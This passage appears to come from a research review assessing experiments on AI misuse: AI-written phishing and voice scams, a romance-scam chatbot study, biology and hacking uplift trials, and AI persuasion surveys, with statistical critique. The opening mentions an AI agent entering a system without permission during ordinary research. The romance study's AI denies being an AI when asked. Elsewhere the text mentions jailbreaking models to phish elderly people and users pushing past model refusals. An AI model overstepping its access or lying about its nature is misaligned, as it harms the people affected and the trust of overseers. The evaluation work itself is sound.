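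The breach shows that an agent can enter a system without permission while doing ordinary research. Researchers who give an agent internet access therefore need a defined scope, live monitoring and a plan for promptly telling the owners of any system it enters, even if the task has nothing to do with hacking. We can infer little about the agent's skill, because the public facts don't include how it got in. We also can't tell how often such breaches happen, because nobody has published how many similar runs stayed within bounds.

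## Phishing and scam experiments on volunteers

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that looks legitimate to get the recipient to click on a link, reveal a password or send money. Phishing is hard to test because people who know that a fake message is coming read every message with more suspicion. If participants were fully warned, the experiment would only measure how well people spot fakes when they are looking for them.

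### How the tests work

Most researchers therefore use partial disclosure. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited people around universities by offering a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect "targeted marketing emails", but did not say that the emails would imitate phishing or that the study would record clicks. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, invited older people to join "a behavioral study on emails".

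Researchers randomly assign each volunteer to a source of messages, such as a human expert or an AI. Every email contains a link unique to its recipient, so a server can record who clicked without collecting a password or installing anything. Afterwards, the researchers reveal the test, explain how to recognise phishing, and delete the personal data they gathered.

Revealing the test as soon as someone clicks spares that person worry, but it also prepares them for the next email, and they may warn others. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long workplace test that sent each employee at most one fake email a month, at a random time, to reduce these warnings between colleagues.

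A vague invitation can bias click rates in either direction. Heiding and Lermen think their volunteers were unusually cautious, because they knew about the email study and got several messages within days. But a volunteer who signed up for marketing emails may click because they think the study requires it. The difference between randomly assigned groups is therefore more trustworthy than any single group's click rate.

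### Whether AI matched human experts

The 2024 study had 101 participants in four groups. For two of the groups, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personalized email. For one of these two groups, the researchers could correct the email before sending it. The published percentages imply the counts below.

| Source of the email | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
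|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. For a click rate $\hat p$ among $n$ people, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

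$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For AI alone, $\hat p = 14/26 = 0.538$, which gives $(0.612 \pm 0.205)/1.148$, or 35% to 71%.

AI alone beat the generic email by 42 percentage points, with an interval whose low end is 17 points. The comparison with experts is much less certain. Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed "on par with human experts", but the data are compatible with anything from AI being about 26 points worse to about 26 points better. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 people per group.

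Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, and the researchers suggest that the true click rates may be higher because some people never check their email. Dividing the 44 clicks by 60 would give a misleading 73%, because clicking was one of the ways to count as active. The calculation would include everyone who clicked but exclude many who saw the email and ignored it.

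The human experts also had a different task from the AI. The experts wrote one email inviting all 24 recipients to become research assistants, while the AI tailored each message. By mistake, the link in 11 of the experts' emails extended to the end of the text instead of covering only a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. Without the error, the AI might have had a higher click rate than the experts, though 13 people are too few to tell.

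The generic email was a weak baseline. It advertised a $320 workshop starting on 1 February 2024, while the experts' email had an application deadline in November 2024. If both went out in the same weeks, the workshop was long over. An email's topic can also greatly affect how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on 7,225 students in which 37.3% of recipients clicked on an email containing a threat about course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the emails. The 42-point lead over generic spam therefore combines the effects of AI, personal details and a more attractive offer.

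### A larger test at a university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, compared AI with human writers more fairly. They tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The AI used the same kind of public information and the same invented senders.

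| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

The human expert's phishing messages had more than twice the click rate of the AI's, and chance is an unlikely explanation, since the interval for the human's rate is 17% to 34%. But the human result reflects the skill of only one expert. The researchers also used fairly small models that they could run on their own computers, partly to protect employees' privacy, and a leading commercial model might have done better.

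Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate on phishing emails. Only employees with information online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any, so much of that comparison is between different kinds of people. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have information online, and about 6% clicked. AI personalisation raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that group's. It made little difference among employees with the most information online (6.3% for personalised emails, compared with 5.3% and 5.6% for the two generic emails).

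All employees received a notice about the training a week before the first fake email. The notice probably reduced clicks, since people clicked more without a warning in earlier work that Czybik and colleagues cite.

### From a click to a loss

Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people clicked (11%, interval 6% to 18%). The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can get older people to click, but not whether they do so more often than other scams. It also can't rank the models that wrote the emails. Emails from Meta's model got 8 clicks out of 91 and emails from OpenAI's got none out of 33, but a true click rate of up to 10% could still produce no clicks in 33 emails. Reuters, which helped design the study, reports that the researchers tested only nine different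 emails, so a model's click rate depended heavily on one or two texts.

The 12 people Heiding and Lermen call "compromised" had only opened a harmless page. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

A click is only an early step towards a loss. The invented example below adds delivery and payment steps to the earlier example about passwords. Each percentage is a share of the row above.

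| Step | Ordinary scam | AI-written scam |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Delivered | 6,000 (60%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Clicked | 300 (5%) | 900 (10%) |
| Entered card details | 60 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
| Lost money | 6 (10%) | 9 (10%) |

For the AI-written scam, the loss rate is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09%, compared with 0.06% for the ordinary one. AI doubles the click rate among people who receive the email and triples the total number of clicks, but the loss rate rises by only half because a smaller share of those who click enter their card details. The amount each victim loses could also differ.

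Opening an email is even weaker evidence, since the recipient may only have found the subject line interesting. In the experiment on 7,225 students, women opened more of the emails than men did but were no more likely to click.

Mail filters affect the first step, and experimenters often bypass them. Heiding and colleagues edited their generic spam until common email programs accepted it, and the German university set its filter to let the test emails through. This isolates the effect of the message on its readers, but it doesn't measure any advantage AI has in getting past filters. In the invented example, such a test would find that the click rate doubled but miss that the number of clicks tripled. Some security software also creates false clicks by opening links automatically to check them.

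Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimated the profitability of phishing in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of the 101-person study. They found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payment, so they used figures from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. For an attacker who could otherwise earn an average American wage, they calculated that fully automated phishing loses $11 an hour at the low figure and makes $310 an hour at the high one. They also assumed that a click is worth the same whichever email produced it. Their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is therefore much less certain than the study's click rates.

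### Scam calls

The largest voice experiment was a survey, because researchers can't easily surprise volunteers with a frightening phone call. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Overall, 16.5% said yes or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36%, for a call that used a cloned voice to impersonate a sister in distress.

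These figures measure what people expect they would do, and they count "unsure" as compliance. The survey had 37 versions with about 110 participants each on average, so the 36% could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 45%. The story mattered as well as the voice. A human voice asking for a donation got 32.6%, according to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*.

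In the survey, participants recognised AI voices as AI about 70% of the time but identified human voices correctly only 24% to 46% of the time. This suggests that being in the study made them suspicious of every voice, which would make the AI voices look easier to detect than they are.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), paid volunteers played a secretary at an invented company and answered three live calls from an AI, one of which tried to extract a password or other confidential information. The researchers could see whether people disclosed information, a later step in a scam than clicking a link, without endangering anyone's real data. But volunteers risked nothing by giving away an invented password, and 781 of the 1,099 people who took up the study left without finishing it. The researchers gave four groups increasingly strong warnings about confidential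 information, but recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so other differences between the groups could affect the comparison.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closer to a real family emergency scam. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned the voice of one person in each pair and used it to call the other from a familiar number. They found the calls highly persuasive, but the study was too small to show how often such a scam would succeed, and it had no control group to show how much the cloned voice adds to the scam's success.

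### A week with an AI or human partner

In a romance scam, the scammer spends weeks or months building an emotional bond before asking for money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this bond-building stage in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each volunteer would text with two people for seven days. One of the two was actually an AI. The conversations were platonic, and on the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

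Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew. Among the remaining 22, 46% (about 10 people) installed the AI's app and 18% (about 4) installed the human's. Participants also trusted the AI more than the human, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007).

The app result is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Because everyone had both partners, its strength depends on how many people installed both apps, which the researchers do not report. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and p = 0.18 if none of them did. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some people may have installed only the AI's app because they preferred that kind of app. The researchers could have solved this by randomizing which partner recommended which app.

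The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. They lacked the experience of professional scammers and, unlike many scammers, were not forced to work by threats. The AI was also more engaging, and participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Its constant attention makes the experiment an unfair comparison of conversational skill, but that attention is part of what a criminal would gain from using AI. However, people who worked in scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists take over when it is time to extract money, a stage the experiment did not test.

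An ethics board approved the deception because it judged the risk to be no greater than in everyday online messaging. The researchers excluded people in severe distress, reviewed the chats twice a day, and let participants delete their data after the debriefing. They reported no harm. However, the AI denied being an AI when participants asked, and one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Unlike clicking a dummy link, chatting with the AI can create an attachment that the debriefing then has to break.

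### Testing employees without their consent

None of the 7,741 university employees gave individual consent, and they could not opt out. Czybik and colleagues argue that this added little risk. The training was already mandatory, and an elected staff council had approved it. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four unsuitable ones. They recorded clicks anonymously, and nobody was penalized. An employer could also argue that criminals don't ask permission, and that testing only people who agree would miss some of those most at risk.

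Employees would have received generic phishing emails anyway. The main objection is that the researchers also searched the web for thousands of employees and had an AI turn the results into personal profiles. A council can speak for staff on working conditions, but its approval of a training programme doesn't mean each employee agreed to be profiled. Employees also can't easily object to something their employer requires. The benefit to them is uncertain, since Czybik and colleagues cite some studies in which phishing training helps and others in which it has little effect.

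Another worry is that tests become more intrusive over time. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that starts with simple, anonymous phishing tests and finds them too unrealistic. The university then trains a language model on its staff's emails and records who uses the login on a copy of its website. Each step makes the test more realistic, and the last measures whether staff disclose their login details instead of whether they click. But staff who accepted the first test might well have refused the last.

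The employers' case is strong for generic tests, which are routine and reveal little about anyone, but weaker for personalised ones. The university could have let employees refuse the profiling and sent generic emails to those who did, so they would still have had the training. It would have had to ask beforehand, because nobody can remove one person's result from anonymous data. Refusals would have made the personalised group less representative, but the researchers could have reported how many people refused.

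## Testing whether AI helps novices with harmful tasks

The hard parts of testing whether AI helps attackers are finding a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one and recruiting enough people to detect a difference. Unlike phishing tests, these experiments don't depend on surprise. Hong and colleagues' trial, the largest of its kind in a laboratory, used a well-matched task but recruited too few people.

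### How the laboratory trial worked

Hong and colleagues ran the trial at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, and participants attended 37 on average.

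Participants attempted five tasks. The three "core" tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Someone who fails at any of these cannot build a virus from its genetic sequence, so the main outcome was success at all three. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so finishing all five would not produce anything dangerous.

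For each task, participants received a goal but no method. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones and work out how to use the equipment. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study.

The two groups worked in separate rooms on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, and blocked email and messaging apps so participants could not ask an expert for help. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including ones released during the trial, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers.

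An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers shuffled the samples from both groups together before passing them to assessors, who did not know which group each sample came from. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success at virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They made this change before learning who was in which group, which reduced the risk of biasing the result.

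Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions as not completing, in line with the intention-to-treat approach. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
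| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

### How many people a trial needs

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to guess the success rate without AI ($p_1$) and with it ($p_2$). If each group has $n$ people, the difference between the observed rates varies by chance, with a standard error of

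$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A one-sided 5% test concludes that AI helps only if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in only 5% of trials. To pass that line in 90% of trials, which is what 90% power means, the true difference must be another 1.282 standard errors above it. Setting the true difference equal to 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

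$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With these rates, the formula gives 8.57 × 0.393 / 0.0467, or about 72 people per group. The researchers calculated about 75 and recruited slightly more.

The plan failed because the researchers assumed success rates that were far too high. They expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. When success is rare in both groups, the difference between them also tends to be small. The sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference, so a smaller difference requires more participants.

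| Assumed success rates, without and with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% (the researchers' plan) | 72 |
| 12% and 27% (forecasters' median guesses) | 115 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% (AI doubles the actual rate) | 347 |
| 6.6% and 9.2% (AI multiplies the actual rate by 1.4) | 1,789 |
| 50% and 70% (AI multiplies a common outcome by 1.4) | 99 |

Reliably detecting a doubling would therefore have taken 694 people spending 156 hours each, or more than 100,000 hours of laboratory time. The actual trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026).

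Asking experts for better guesses might not have helped. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were in. The 17 virologists' median guess was 30% success without AI and 40% with it. Thirty "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, guessed 8% and 16%, which was closer but still too high. A larger pilot study would have been a better guide, but it would have needed to last for weeks.

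Researchers can also choose a task that is more likely to reveal a difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends one that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because AI cannot raise a success rate that is already close to 100%. Hong and colleagues' core tasks met that standard, but they were also too hard for almost everyone who had AI. Ideally, people would rarely finish the task without AI and often finish it with AI, but researchers may not know which tasks fit that description until they run the trial.

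### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The test of the main outcome gave P = 0.759, meaning that if AI had made no difference, the AI group would still have had at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time. The result therefore gives no reason to think that AI helped, but also little reason to rule out a moderate benefit. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17% of its members, for the difference to be statistically significant.

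Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance would have been 73% if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

The trial does rule out very large effects. With four successes among 77 people, the AI group's underlying success rate was probably between 2% and 13% (95% interval). That range excludes the 40.4% in the researchers' plan and the forecasters' median guess of 27%. The trial is therefore evidence against the view that mid-2025 chatbots could turn a quarter of such novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it provides little evidence either way about a rise of a few points.

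Because so few people succeeded, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. The model treats AI's effects on the tasks as related but not necessarily equal, and accounts for differences in skill between people. For a typical task of this kind, the AI group's estimated success rate was 1.42 times the internet group's. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

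This is moderate evidence of a modest benefit. The researchers used the statistical model only after finding that few people had completed the tasks, and a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task does not imply the same gain in completing the whole sequence. For the core sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though slightly fewer people in the AI group completed it. The model attributes that shortfall mostly to chance because the AI group did better on most of the separate tasks. This is reasonable if AI helps in similar ways across tasks, but less so if one core task is a bottleneck that AI doesn't help with.

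### What the intermediate steps add

A pass-or-fail outcome treats someone who nearly succeeded the same as someone who never started. Recording how far each person got captures more information. Some steps also have success rates near 50%, where the same proportional gain is much easier to detect than when success is rare. In the table of sample sizes, detecting a 1.4-fold gain takes 99 people per group for the common outcome and 1,789 for the rare one.

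The AI group led at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps are not independent. People have to finish one step of a task before the next, so a few extra participants who get started can put their group ahead at several later steps. Treating the steps as independent would therefore overstate the evidence, because it would imply that chance gives the AI group a lead this large only about once in 180,000 trials. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the furthest step each person reached in a task as a single result. On that measure, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

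AI showed the clearest sign of a benefit in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive. The AI group's success rate was 1.25 times the internet group's (P = 0.059), and its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). However, this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, possibly for reasons connected with their group. The researchers tested four tasks, and if AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would give a P value of 0.059 or lower about 22% of the time.

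An early lead also does not guarantee more successes at the end. Suppose 40 of 100 novices without AI reach the last step and 10 finish. With AI, 60 of 100 reach it, but the extra 20 are weaker participants who needed the AI's help to get through the earlier steps, and none of them can do the last one, so only 10 finish. Something like this may have happened with DNA assembly, where the AI group led at every step except the last.

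How researchers define a step matters too. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which they could do on a computer. In Hong and colleagues' study, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most appeared to have failed at the hands-on work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave a different account, based on participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Many participants had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and counting only them raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%).

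| AI group, DNA assembly | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable choice of pieces and method | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recount is convincing evidence of where people went wrong because it is based on what they did, not what they ordered. It cannot show that better advice would have helped the other 31 succeed, since they might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the rest.

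Researchers can learn more about each step of a task by letting every participant attempt it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, so the trial could not measure how those who failed at the first step would have done at the second. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. Every comparison then includes all participants, in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. This design is less realistic, however, because an attacker who fails at one step does not get a fresh start at the next.

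### Why a written test gave a different answer

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that AI helped novices substantially with computer-based work. Of the 57 participants, ten had no science background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

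Novices with AI scored higher than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On questions about human pathogens, for example, novices' accuracy was 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, compared with 31% for experts who had no AI. On one coding task, novices scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

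The study could detect this effect with only 57 people partly because the effect was large and partly because one person can answer many questions. But more questions do not make up for having few people. If the ten who did the written work were unusually good at using AI, more answers from them would not reveal it. Some participants did have experience evaluating language models.

The gap between the two studies is still too large to attribute to chance, and it probably has several causes. A test question already contains the facts needed to answer it, usually in an expert's vocabulary, whereas a novice whose cells are dying has to notice what is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI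 to examine.

Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A wrong answer on a written test affects only one question, but following one in a laboratory can waste days, and the person may not discover which piece of advice caused the problem.

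Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video shows how to hold and move things. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In its early sessions, an AI model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A test without real equipment would not have penalised that mistake.

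Manual skill cannot be the whole explanation, however, because more than half of the people who requested DNA pieces made mistakes before the hands-on stage. Using the AI too little does not seem to be the explanation either, since heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. That comparison is weak, though, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same novices a written test on the laboratory steps before they attempt them. If the novices wrote correct plans with AI's help but could not carry them out, a lack of manual skill would be the likely barrier. If their plans were wrong, better models or prompting might remove much of the difficulty.

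### Trials of AI help with hacking

Hacking is easier to test safely than virus building, because participants can attack simulated systems with the same tools they would use on real ones. In an early study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta gave 62 employees, half of them security experts, an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. This design was seriously flawed because everyone worked without AI first. Practice from the first hour could improve their results in the second and be mistaken for a benefit of AI, while tiredness would have the opposite effect. Meta could have randomly chosen which hour each person had AI.

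In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to attempt three simulated cyberattacks with or without AI. Each attack was a series of challenges, such as finding a weakness and exploiting it. The AI group used chatbots including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The research organisation RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026.

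AI access made little detectable difference to how many people completed an entire attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates as generally not statistically significant.

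An 18-point effect would matter a great deal if it were real, but the trial was too small to tell. If 30% of novices could finish without AI and 48% with it, a trial would need about 122 novices per group to detect the difference with 90% power. This one had fewer than 80 people per group, including all skill levels. It is even harder to tell whether novices gained more than technical participants, because that means comparing two uncertain effects.

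As in the biology trial, AI helped novices mainly at the start, on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. If AI enables slower people to finish, their times will lower the AI group's average speed and hide some of the benefit.

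The two trials also handled safeguards differently. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups. Hong and colleagues removed the main safeguards to measure what the models could contribute. The hacking result is therefore closer to what an ordinary customer could do with a public chatbot in 2025, and may understate what someone could do with an unrestricted model.

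That result was soon out of date. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, running on the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including ones that almost nobody had finished in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot. The whole set cost less than $20 in fees. The researchers used simple prompts that didn't draw on any real security knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process froze.

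That is strong evidence that the old result no longer describes what a novice can do on these challenges. Researchers typed the prompts, so it is not a new human trial. But if an agent needs so little from its user, the user's skill matters much less, and a novice mainly has to install the software and ask. A new trial on the same challenges would probably find a very large effect and reveal little about harder targets. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. They also saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier, so researchers need to restore the target system between runs.

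Competitions can include more people than randomized trials, but participants aren't randomly assigned to use AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did better with AI and less skilled ones did worse, roughly the reverse of the RAND trial's pattern. The teams that used agents may have differed from the others in other ways, so the RAND trial is a better guide to how chatbots affected novices, despite having far fewer people.

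### Biology trials with newer models

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, the AI company Reflection describes the most recent biology trial, which was small and involved no laboratory work. It tested whether Reflection's new Beam model helps novices more than Kimi K3, an existing model, when they plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Assessors checked each plan for 14 elements that it would need to work in a laboratory. This comparison cannot show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone.

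The result was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising in a small trial. For example, with ten people per group and a pass-or-fail outcome, the pass rate would have to rise from roughly 20% to 75% for the difference to be easy to detect. The trial is therefore very weak evidence that Beam adds nothing. Reflection also acknowledges that a written plan does not test laboratory skill or show whether the method would work.

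Small samples are common in this field. A July 2026 comparison of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic and the ten-person trial at Los Alamos. At Los Alamos, three of the five people with AI finished a harmless bacterial experiment on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. A lead at least that large would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck. The same comparison lists a trial that found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but it records no significance test.

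A repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models would be much more informative. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues still list studies with more advanced models as future work. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues, after learning the 2025 result, expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030.

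The forecasters did not have the notebook recount, which gives a reason to expect more than they forecast. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested DNA pieces had used the right pieces and the right method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. The internet group's rate was 18%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people who chose wrongly were just as good at the lab work. Even with a gap that large, a trial would need about 160 people per group to detect it reliably, twice as many as Active Site had.

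## Survey experiments on AI persuasion

Most survey experiments on AI persuasion follow the same plan. Participants read a political statement and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Researchers often average the answers to three similar questions to reduce the effect of a careless answer. Software then randomly assigns each person to a text chat with an AI that argues for the statement or to a control group, which may chat with an AI about a neutral topic or have no conversation. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. Some researchers also contact participants weeks or months later to see how much of the change remains.

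The control group is necessary even though everyone gives a rating beforehand, because ratings change for reasons unrelated to the chat, especially if researchers choose people by their first answer. For example, some people who rate a policy below 40 will have answered more negatively than usual and will give a higher rating the second time whatever happens in between. If the average rating rises by 12 points in the chat group and 3 in the control group, the estimated effect of the chat is 9 points.

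### What the first rating adds

Because assignment is random, researchers could skip the first rating and compare only the final ones. That estimate would be right on average but imprecise, because people's opinions of a policy range from 0 to 100 and a chat may move them by only 10 points. The first rating accounts for most of the differences between people. Researchers use it to predict each person's final rating, then measure how much higher the final ratings are for people who had the persuasive chat than for control participants who started at the same level. As a regression, this is

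$$Y_i = a + bT_i + cX_i + e_i,$$

where $X_i$ is person $i$'s first rating, $Y_i$ is the final one, and $T_i$ is 1 for the persuasive chat and 0 for the control group. The term $e_i$ is whatever the first rating doesn't explain, and $b$ is the estimated effect of the chat.

With $n$ people in each group, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in final ratings, and a correlation of $r$ between first and final ratings, the standard error of $b$ is roughly

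$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r^2)}{n}}.$$

In a hypothetical experiment with 500 people per group, suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 28$ and the first and final ratings have a correlation of $r = 0.85$. If the researchers ignore the first rating, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. Adjusting for the first rating narrows this to 1.8 points. Without it, they would need about 1,800 people per group for the same precision.

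Asking participants for a rating first can also bias the results, because they may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or guess what the study is about. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning some participants to skip the first rating.

### Policies and candidates in 2025

Two large studies appeared in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, reported three experiments with 19 AI models and 707 political positions. The experiments had 42,357 different British participants, or 76,977 if people are counted once for each experiment they joined.

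The experiments were this large because they compared ways of making AI more persuasive, and some of the differences were tiny. Giving the AI information about the participant added only 0.43 points. With the invented numbers above, an experiment would need about 18,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The AI moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points when instructed to supply facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told only to be persuasive. A chat with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for reading a 200-word message it had written.

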